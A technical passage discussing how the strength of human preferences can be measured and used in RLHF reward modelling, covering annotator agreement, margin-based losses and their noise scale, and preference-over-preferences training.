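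Annotators often disagree about strength. When several people rated the same pairs for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), their agreement on direction and strength together was 0.489, where 1 would be perfect. Kaufmann and colleagues also used MultiPref's ratings of preferences as "slight" or "clear", again comparing each annotator only with themselves. Using these ratings raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Using agreement between annotators instead of the ratings raised the score by 3.0 points. But agreement is a pooled choice frequency, so this result is not an independent check on Bradley–Terry scores.

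Khorasani and colleagues studied whether margins based on strength ratings could also be used to determine a prompt's noise scale, q. In one version of their training loss, a comparison's score is (d − m)/q, where d is the difference in rewards and m is the margin. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q, which determines q. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, the result is 0 whatever q is. Margins that add up exactly as utility differences do therefore cannot determine q. A single pair of responses is never enough to determine it either, and most prompts in their data have only one pair.

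In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid rating scales by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The two preferences can concern different prompts, much as in Suppes and Winet's example of a woman choosing whether to trade in her toaster or her floor waxer. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, training pushes the reward difference between A and B above the difference between C and D.

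Chittepu and colleagues compared reward differences with gaps between scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI responses. The correlation was strongest for a version of their method trained on randomly chosen pairs of preferences. This is weak evidence about the intensity of human preferences, because AI models assigned the scores and the researchers used the same scores to decide which preference in each pair was stronger. If people judged which of their own preferences was stronger, their answers could rank each annotator's preferences across prompts. The answers could not show whether one annotator's strong preference matters more than another's, because no annotator would compare their preferences with someone else's.
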